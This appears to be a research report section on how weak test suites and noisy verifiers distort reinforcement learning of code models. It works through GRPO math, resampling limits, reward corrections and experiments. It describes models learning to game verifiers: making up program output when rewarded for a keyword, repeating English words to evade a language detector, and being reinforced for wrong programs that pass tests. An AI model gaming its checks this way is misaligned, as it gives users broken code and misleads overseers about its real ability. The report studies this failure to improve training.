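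Other verdicts depend on details that the description may not specify. Yu and colleagues summarize django-10973 as a request to use `subprocess.run` and `PGPASSWORD`, and don't mention numeric passwords. In judging the 25 patches, they assume that Django should accept such passwords. The gold patch supports that assumption, but someone who reads only the issue could reasonably expect every password to be text.

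In a similar scikit-learn task, a user could specify a number of data points as a fraction of the dataset, which did not always give a whole number. The original tests used values for which rounding and cutting off the decimals give the same answer, and STING added values for which they differ. For 2.6 points, rounding gives 3 and cutting off the decimals gives 2. If neither the issue nor the documentation specifies which method to use, a patch that chooses differently from the developers is not clearly wrong.

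Because of missing details like these, Wang and colleagues also couldn't decide whether most of their 77 patches were correct. The gold patch can't always show whether another patch is correct either, because it may contain mistakes itself. In one SymPy task, generated code had to include a comma after the element of a single-element *tuple* (a fixed list in Python), as Python requires. Wang and colleagues report that the gold patch always adds the comma, while the tool's patch leaves it out for an empty tuple. The gold patch would therefore write an empty tuple as `(,)`, which is not valid Python, and the tool's patch would correctly write `()`.

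## What does a false-positive rate mean when passing the tests is the reward?

Test suites accept the same wrong programs every time, so rewarding a model for passing them can teach it to write those programs more often. If a suite accepted wrong programs at random, the main effect would be slower training.

### The expected reward on one task

Suppose a share *q* of the programs that a model writes for a task is correct. Since a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is the share of all programs, correct and wrong, that pass:

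$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = q\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-q)\cdot\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,q$$

With a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a model that never solves the task still gets an average reward of 0.1, and a model that solves it half the time gets 0.55.

Training can change a model's FPR, because the FPR is an average over the wrong programs the model writes, and training changes which ones those are. If both rates were fixed, a model could get more reward only by writing more correct programs. But a model that replaces its other wrong programs with the flawed `largest` from earlier, which passes every test, gets more reward without solving the task more often. An FPR measured on people's submissions therefore doesn't show how much reward a model can gain this way.

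### Three passes out of eight

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of programs for the same task. It computes each program's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the program's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

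Suppose that in a group of eight, two correct programs and one wrong one pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. The last column shows what would happen if the tests rejected the wrong program:

| Programs | Advantage with the false positive | Advantage with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| 1 wrong, accepted by the weak tests | +1.29 | −0.58 |
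| 5 other wrong programs | −0.77 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces the false positive exactly as much as the correct programs, and it reinforces the correct programs less than it would with perfect tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### If the errors were random

Suppose instead that each verdict is partly a matter of luck. Every correct program passes with probability TPR and every wrong one with probability FPR, whatever its particular mistake. The difference between the two average rewards is *Youden's index*:

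$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

*J* is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that pass correct and wrong programs equally often. It is negative if wrong programs pass more often than correct ones.

Subtracting the average reward leaves a correct program with *J*(1 − *q*) and a wrong one with −*Jq*. With perfect tests, these would be 1 − *q* and −*q*. Random errors therefore shrink the learning signal by the factor *J*, but don't change its direction as long as *J* is positive. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Noise-corrected GRPO* for the average update in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The usual version shrinks the update by a further factor.

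Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where many such updates lead. In their simplest model, the share *p* of wrong programs changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* is the size of the updates and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive (apart from the minus sign), so the sign of *J* determines the outcome:

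- If *J* is above 0, the share of wrong programs falls towards zero.
- If *J* is 0, there is no systematic change.
- If *J* is below 0, the share of wrong programs rises towards 100%.

The title refers to the conclusion that random errors affect the rate of learning but not its fate, provided *J* is positive. With a *J* of 0.5, for example, training would take roughly twice as many steps. By this standard, code datasets look fairly safe, since the rates that Shi and colleagues measured on human submissions for problems with one correct answer give a *J* of about 0.75 for CodeContests and 0.82 for CodeContests+.

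The model also predicts that false negatives slow the last stage of training more than false positives do. If every correct program passes, the rewards hardly vary once most programs are correct, and dividing by their small standard deviation strengthens the updates. False negatives keep the standard deviation larger, so the updates are weaker. But in Rad and colleagues' fairly short training runs, false positives did more harm.

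The result depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the program is correct, not on which program it is.
- The model writes at least a few correct programs to begin with, since training of this kind cannot reinforce a program that never appears.
- The updates are small and use fresh samples.
- There is no *KL penalty*, a term that many training set-ups add to keep the model close to its original version.

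With a KL penalty, even random errors affect the final result. In Rad and colleagues' equations, training settles at a point where some programs are still wrong, and that point depends on *J*. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that random errors lower the final accuracy if the penalty's strength stays the same.

### Tests make the same mistake every time

Test suites violate the first assumption because, as Zhang points out, a fixed suite accepts the same wrong program every time. An FPR of 10% means that a tenth of the model's wrong programs always pass and the rest always fail, not that every wrong program has a one-in-ten chance of passing. The reward therefore doesn't favor a correct program over a false positive, however high the suite's *J* is.

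A dataset can also have a positive average *J* while *J* is negative for some of its tasks. In the SWE-Bench Pro task from flipt, the tests reject a correct patch and accept one that repeats the developers' old mistake. Training on that task would favour the mistake even if the tests for every other task were perfect.

Suppose a language model writes a correct program for a task 5% of the time, a wrong program that passes the tests 20% of the time, and a program that fails them 75% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 20 of every 95 wrong ones, so *J* is about 0.79. If the tests' errors were random, then under Rad and colleagues' model nearly all the language model's programs would eventually be correct.

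Now suppose that each round of training scales a program's probability by its reward alone. For simplicity, let a pass double the program's weight and a failure leave it unchanged, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%:

| Rounds of training | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 8% | 32% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 46% | 43% | 57% |
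| 5 | 18% | 73% | 9% | 91% |
| Limit | 20% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The pass rate reaches 100%, but only 20% of the programs are correct. Training removes the rejected programs but keeps the ratio at one correct program to four false positives, so the 80% false discovery rate before training becomes the model's error rate afterwards. The model solves the task four times as often as before, but its pass rate greatly exaggerates the improvement.

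This is an idealisation. A real model uses the same parameters for every task, so what it learns on other tasks may make either the correct program or the false positive more likely on this one. A KL penalty would also keep the model from reaching the limit.

The result also depends on the update rule. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO without a KL penalty, common programs gain faster than rare ones with the same reward. When programs are labelled correctly, whichever correct solution was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. A false positive earns the same reward as a correct program, so under the same equations the false positive in this example would replace every other program, and the model would always pass the tests but never be correct.

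Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the model writes answers with that property often enough for training to reinforce it. A wrong program that would pass the tests does no harm if the model never writes it. The survey found no theory for exploitable errors in group-based training comparable to Rad and colleagues' theory for random ones.

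### Why hard tasks suffer most

By Bayes' rule, most passes are false when correct programs are rare enough. In group-based training, this means that many groups reward nothing but mistakes. The table assumes groups of eight independent samples, with tests that accept every correct program and 10% of the model's wrong ones:

| Share of programs that are correct | Groups with at least one correct program | Groups in which every pass is a false positive |
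|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 57% | 25% |
| 1% | 8% | 53% |

If all eight programs in a group are incorrect, perfect tests would reject them all. Every program would then get the same reward, so the group would have no effect on the model. If weak tests pass even one of them, that program gets a higher reward than those that fail, and the model is trained to write incorrect programs like it.

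Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, twice what each passing program gets when three pass. El Mansouri and colleagues note that the division makes training more stable but introduces a bias related to task difficulty. A rare false positive on a hard task gets the same extra weight as a rare correct program.

Hard tasks lose more even when the errors are random. For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula multiplies the average update by

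$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation that the rewards would have with perfect tests, and *σ̃* is their actual standard deviation. With the same 10% FPR, the update keeps about 90% of its strength on a task that the model solves half the time. On a task that it solves 1% of the time, it keeps only about 29%, because false passes make the rewards vary much more than they should.

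### Sampling until something passes

False positives also limit what a model can achieve without further training. A simple way to use a weak model on a hard task is to sample programs until one passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that extra attempts cannot make up for tests that accept incorrect programs.

More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make the passing program any more likely to be correct. Let *m* be the expected reward from the formula above, which is also the chance that one attempt passes. After at most *K* attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

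$$\frac{q\cdot\text{TPR}}{m}\left[1-(1-m)^K\right]$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one program passes, and it approaches 1 as *K* grows. The fraction in front is the share of passing programs that are correct, and it doesn't depend on *K*. For the model that writes 5% correct programs and 20% false positives, the results are:

| Maximum attempts | Correct result, weak tests | Correct result, perfect tests |
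|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 15% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 20% | 99% |

The limit is the same 20% as in the idealised training example, because both processes discard failures and keep the same mixture of passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the equivalent method of choosing at random among all passing programs. It shows that the loss from false positives is at most the number of attempts times the average FPR. With few attempts and a low FPR, the tests can therefore seem almost perfect, and the limit appears only with more attempts.

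Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to choose programs and the strengthened suites to decide which were correct. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and tasks where the original and added tests gave inconsistent results were left out. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's first program was more likely to be correct than a weak model's program that had passed the original tests.

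Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile solutions. That may be true, but a lower share of correct programs would raise these models' false discovery rate even if their wrong programs were no harder to catch. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks analysed. Some of the added tests may also require behaviour that the descriptions don't specify, especially on MBPP, which would make the limit look lower than it is.

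The paper also describes a simplified model with only two kinds of task, based on the results for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The last two columns follow from these numbers:

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Correct on one attempt | Passes that are wrong | Limit with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58% | 87% | 4% | 96% |
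| Hard | 42% | 13% | 63% | 37% |

Over all tasks, unlimited attempts would raise the pass rate to 100% but the share of correct results only from 56% to 72%.

In this model, one failed attempt also raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. Passes on later attempts therefore come mostly from hard tasks, where most passing programs are incorrect. If the harm from a hidden bug exceeds about 60% of the value of a correct program, attempting a task known to be hard does more harm than good on average.

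Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples from four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. If false positives were harmful enough, the best number was zero. How much harm to assume depends on the use, since a bug in security software can do far more damage than one in a throwaway script.

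The researchers also asked models to follow rules for naming variables, limiting the length of lines and functions, and adding comments. The false positives, which passed only the original HumanEval tests, broke these rules more often than programs that also passed the added tests, for every model and every rule tested. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because hard tasks produce more false positives and may also lead to messier code.

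Developers also use resampling to produce training data: they keep the programs that pass and train a model to imitate them. The false discovery rate is then the share of wrong programs in that data. Stroebl and colleagues expect these wrong programs to limit how much the model can gain, unless the tests improve or a stronger model writes the programs, but they did not run an experiment to check this.

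### Correcting the reward for known error rates

In October 2025, two teams proposed ways to adjust the reward for a verifier's mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two corrections. The *backward correction* replaces the reward *r* with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

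If the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 10%, a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. On average, a correct program earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0. These are the rewards that perfect tests would give. But the method requires both error rates, and if *J* is small, dividing by it magnifies the random variation in the rewards.

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR. In the same example, it gives a pass a weight of 0.2 and a failure a weight of −0.8. Correct programs have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong programs less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities must add up to 100%. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

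El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward formula and estimate both rates before training. They set aside 20% of a labelled dataset and corrupt half of the correct answers, for instance by adding bugs to code. They then count the verifier's mistakes on each half. The number of labelled answers needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/*J*², so halving *J* quadruples it. The FPR is estimated on inserted bugs, which may be easier or harder to catch than the model's own mistakes.

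Both teams found that GRPO cancels a simple correction to the reward because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If three of eight programs pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1.29 whether its reward is 1 or 1.29. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections without this normalisation. El Mansouri and colleagues either leave out the division or replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be with perfect rewards.

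These corrections don't solve the problem with test suites, because each gives every pass on a task the same value. A false positive that always passes is still reinforced as much as a correct program. If a code suite never rejects a correct program, the forward correction gives every pass a weight of 0 and every failure a weight of −1. In the idealised example, that would again remove the rejected programs and leave one correct program for every four false positives. Distinguishing correct programs from false positives requires information beyond the original verdict, such as another test or a careful reader.

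Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on an answer's content, and that their formulas then leave some bias. Both corrections still helped in a trial where the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format and the same answer to a question always received the same verdict. But the false positives in that trial were scattered arbitrarily among the wrong answers, so the model had no general pattern to learn. In code, differently written programs can share the same mistake and all pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had tested either team's corrections against false positives that a model can learn to produce.

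## What happened when models were trained on tests that accept wrong programs?

Training usually still worked when researchers added random mistakes to the reward, although it was sometimes slower. When they added mistakes that a model could learn to trigger, some models stopped improving early and others lost nearly all their ability at the task. The most careful experiment with a real test suite found that MBPP's original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but hardly affected the model's results on new tasks. However, that model was small and learned little from either set of tests.

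### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 MBPP tasks and evaluated them on 90 others. The model wrote 16 programs at a time for a task, and each program's reward was the share of the task's three tests that it passed. In the main experiment, each time a task came up, the researchers reversed every test result for all 16 programs with a fixed probability.

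The table shows the best score that Qwen3 8B reached in each run, averaged over four runs per row. Before training, it scored 48.7%.

| Chance of reversal | Best score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 88.0% |
| 40% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |

Zhang cites the study by Plesner and colleagues as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% random error with little loss in performance, but they don't claim such a threshold because their results are too uncertain. At fixed points late in training, the average loss was below one percentage point for every error rate they tried up to 20%. But at 20%, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

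These errors did so little damage because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Reversing all the results in a group flips the sign of every program's advantage. With a 20% chance of reversal, four updates in five push the model in the right direction and one pushes it equally hard in the wrong direction, so on average 60% of the learning signal remains. At 50%, the right and wrong updates cancel out. The model still improved a little at 50%, probably because it was also penalized for failing to put its program in a code block, and the researchers never corrupted that penalty.

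Random errors appeared to do more harm when the researchers reversed results separately by program or by test than when they reversed whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 89.1% for errors by group, 86.4% for errors by program, and 85.4% for errors by individual test result. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, even though the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which of their mistakes caused the decline. But unlike random reversals, a judge's mistakes depend on the program, so a model can learn to write programs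 that the judge wrongly accepts.

The paper states that its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots, the kind of error that a fixed test suite makes. The study also couldn't detect blind spots in MBPP's own tests, because it used the original three tests per task for the error-free rewards and the final scores. For example, a program that deletes every copy of a letter, instead of only the first and last, would have counted as correct in both training and scoring.

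Rad and colleagues tested their theory in a similar way. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks for two passes through the data and added random false positives and false negatives at different rates. The model's accuracy on new tasks rose when *J*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was above zero, and fell when *J* was below zero. This result supports the theory for random errors, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the same wrong program passes every time.

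### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied consistent errors in arithmetic, where a computer can always check the true answer. Their models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, had to solve problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With correct rewards, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then built different mistakes into the verifier:

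| Mistake in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

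A verifier that accepted answers close enough to the correct one was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50 of training. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" started with the word and then solved most problems properly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and made up the program's output. For the problem above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

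The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases to find out what made the difference. Training collapsed when a phrase was common in the untrained model's answers and the answers containing it were worse than average. When the phrase was common but the answers containing it were better than average, the model usually just stopped improving early. Rare phrases that came with worse answers tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

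The initial false-positive rate poorly predicted how much the models were harmed. In one test, a verifier that accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low, accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted both, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo3. *J* is also a poor predictor if it is measured only before training.

Even very frequent false negatives did less lasting damage than false positives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3 learned to evade the language detector by repeating English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

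The researchers also tried using a correct verifier for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage when the models would otherwise have stopped improving early. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step.

A test suite that misses special cases is probably most like the verifier that accepts near misses, since both reward work that is almost right. If so, a model trained on such tests would be more likely to stop improving early than to collapse. But Egashira and colleagues chose the errors themselves and tested only arithmetic. They list code among the areas to study next.

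### The same tasks with two sets of tests

Zhang studied the mistakes of a real test suite instead of adding artificial ones. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with GRPO for 400 steps. Five runs used the original MBPP tests (3.1 per task on average) as the reward, and five used only the tests that MBPP+ adds (105.4 per task on average). Both groups of runs used the same tasks, random seeds and other settings.

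Zhang then evaluated the models on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, again using only the added tests. Official MBPP+ scores require a program to pass both the original and the added tests. For 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks, the two sets have no test in common, so a program can pass all the added tests and still fail an original one. Across all runs in the study, about 1.4% of the programs rewarded for passing the added tests failed an original test.

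Before training, Zhang also ran an audit that took little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. Zhang calls all such programs false positives, but some turned out to be correct, so "original-only passes" is a more accurate name.

### Zhang's preregistered results

Zhang preregistered some of the analyses, fixing the questions and criteria before the relevant data existed. The main question was whether training on the original tests would lower scores on new tasks by 1.5 percentage points or more. Models trained on the added tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper bound on that difference was 0.75 at 95% confidence. The original tests met the criterion because this bound is below 1.5 points.

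But both groups of models had improved only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement, and a loss of just under 1.5 points, which would still have met the criterion, would be most of it. The result rules out a large loss in points, but not the loss of a substantial share of the improvement.

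The audit was good at predicting which tasks would reward original-only passes. The *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.80 across 216 tasks and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. Original-only passes made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the 77 training tasks where the audit had found a problem, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

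A strong correlation is not very surprising, because the audit and the training used the same two sets of tests and started from the same model, which changed little in 400 steps. The audit is still useful because it requires only a few samples per task and shows which test suites to repair first.

Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The audit also worked for these models, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 respectively. The upper bound on the loss, averaged over all the evaluation tasks, again stayed below 1.5 points for both.

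The share of original-only passes barely changed during training. In the main experiment, they made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. New runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth either, but Llama had too few runs to be sure. Its test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

Zhang considers this consistent with the theory for random errors. But under that theory, wrong programs should eventually disappear when *J* is positive, and in two of the three models their share of the rewarded programs stayed level. The share should stay level if training reinforces correct programs and programs that pass only the original tests equally. The runs were too short to show which description is better.

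### Zhang's exploratory results

The remaining results come from analyses that Zhang labels exploratory, so they are weaker evidence. The models trained on the original tests earned an average reward of 58.8%, compared with 50.4% for those trained on the added tests. This is the inflation of 8.4 points, and original-only passes account for it almost entirely. They made up 8.8% of all the programs written with the original tests as the reward, or about 15% of the rewarded ones. (The paper once describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded programs, but its counts fit only a share of all programs.)

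Zhang examined all 2,821 original-only passes from the main experiment and confirmed that 1,342 of them, or 47.57%, were wrong. In most of the other cases, the added tests had a problem or the program was only too slow:

| Why a program failed the added tests | Example |
|---|---|
| The reference solution is wrong | For the longest run of capital letters in "Aaa", it returns 0 instead of 1 |
| The input breaks the task's rules | A function for whole numbers receives 1000000.0 |
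| The reference solution follows an unstated rule | The task is to remove names that start with a small letter, but the solution also checks the other letters |
| The description leaves the answer open | Does an empty string count as a balanced expression? |
| The program is correct but slow | It runs out of time on a large input |

The first attempts to classify these programs failed. In a check of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on faults in the tests rather than in the programs. A later check did not support the verdict for six of 20 programs classified as wrong. Zhang then replaced the samples with a review of every case under written rules. As the review found more faults in the added tests, the share of confirmed errors fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and finally to 47.6%.

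The 95% interval for the final figure is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. The corresponding shares were 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for Llama, though Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly. Based on the confirmed errors, the original tests had a false discovery rate of about 7% across all the rewarded programs in the main experiment.

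About half of the programs that passed only the original tests were not confirmed as wrong, so many acceptable programs must have gone unrewarded under the added tests. The experiment therefore compared a suite that accepted more wrong programs with one that rejected more acceptable ones. If both kinds of error slow learning, the small gap between the models may understate the harm from accepting wrong programs. However, the final evaluation also used added tests, which should have favoured the models trained on such tests.

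The untrained models already made the mistakes that the original tests later rewarded. Zhang compared how common 11 recurring wrong outputs were, before and after training, among programs that passed only the original tests. Nine were at least as common before training. In the largest group of confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different, and a search found no signs of tampering with the tests. Zhang concludes that the reward selected existing mistakes and did not teach new ones.

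Training directly reinforced some of these mistakes. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the added tests, so no program that passed both received a positive advantage.

Training on the original tests may also have hurt performance on some of the new tasks. For 47 of the 128 new MBPP tasks, the audit had found programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. On these 47, the models trained on the added tests finished 1.6 points ahead of those trained on the original tests, while on the other 81 there was almost no difference. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and for the DeepSeek model the gap was 1.4 points in the opposite direction.

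Zhang, the study's only author, made the final decision on which programs were wrong, and plans to release the data and analysis scripts, which would let others check those decisions. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks required only short functions. No developer of frontier models appears to have published a similar comparison. A larger model trained for longer could learn to exploit gaps in the tests that these models never found, but it could also write more correct programs from the start and so get less of its reward from incorrect ones.

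### Training on contest problems

HardTests, CodeContests+ and CodeHacker each report that training with their improved tests led to better models. These gains can't be credited to fewer false positives alone, because the tests in CodeContests+, for example, also accept many correct programs that the original tests rejected.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematics and code, tried to separate the effects of the two kinds of error. One experiment added training problems with weak tests that accept wrong programs. Another added problems whose official solution failed the tests or whose tests the researchers could not verify. The paper reports that both kinds of error were harmful, with results ranging from models that stopped improving too early to a complete collapse of training.

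This result is more worrying than Zhang's, but Zhang changed only the tests, while *AceReason-Nemotron* added different problems, which may have affected training for reasons other than weak tests. Contest problems are also usually harder than MBPP tasks, and weak tests should do more damage on hard tasks.

Developers may not know that their training problems have tests that accept wrong programs. The creators of DeepCoder, another code model, reported strict criteria for selecting tests. But when the researchers examined its training set, they found wrong programs that passed all of the selected tests and failed the official ones.

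### Training on repository tasks

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes a model trained with GRPO on SWE-Gym, with a reward for passing the tests. In a random sample of 300 passing patches from two runs on a cleaned version of the dataset, researchers found that 87 were wrong and 97 were correct, and they could not determine the status of the other 116. At least 29% of the sampled patches were therefore wrong, and the share would be 68% if all the undetermined patches were wrong.

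The team had also written new tests, but these rejected only 22 of the 87 wrong patches. Another 45 were for tasks without new tests, and the remaining 20 passed the new tests for their tasks.

The original version of the dataset also rejected many patches that may have been correct. For 29 tasks with overly strict tests, the researchers removed the faulty assertions and regraded 864 patches that had earned no reward. This time, 268 of them (31%) passed. Some of those could still be wrong, since removing assertions makes the tests easier to pass.
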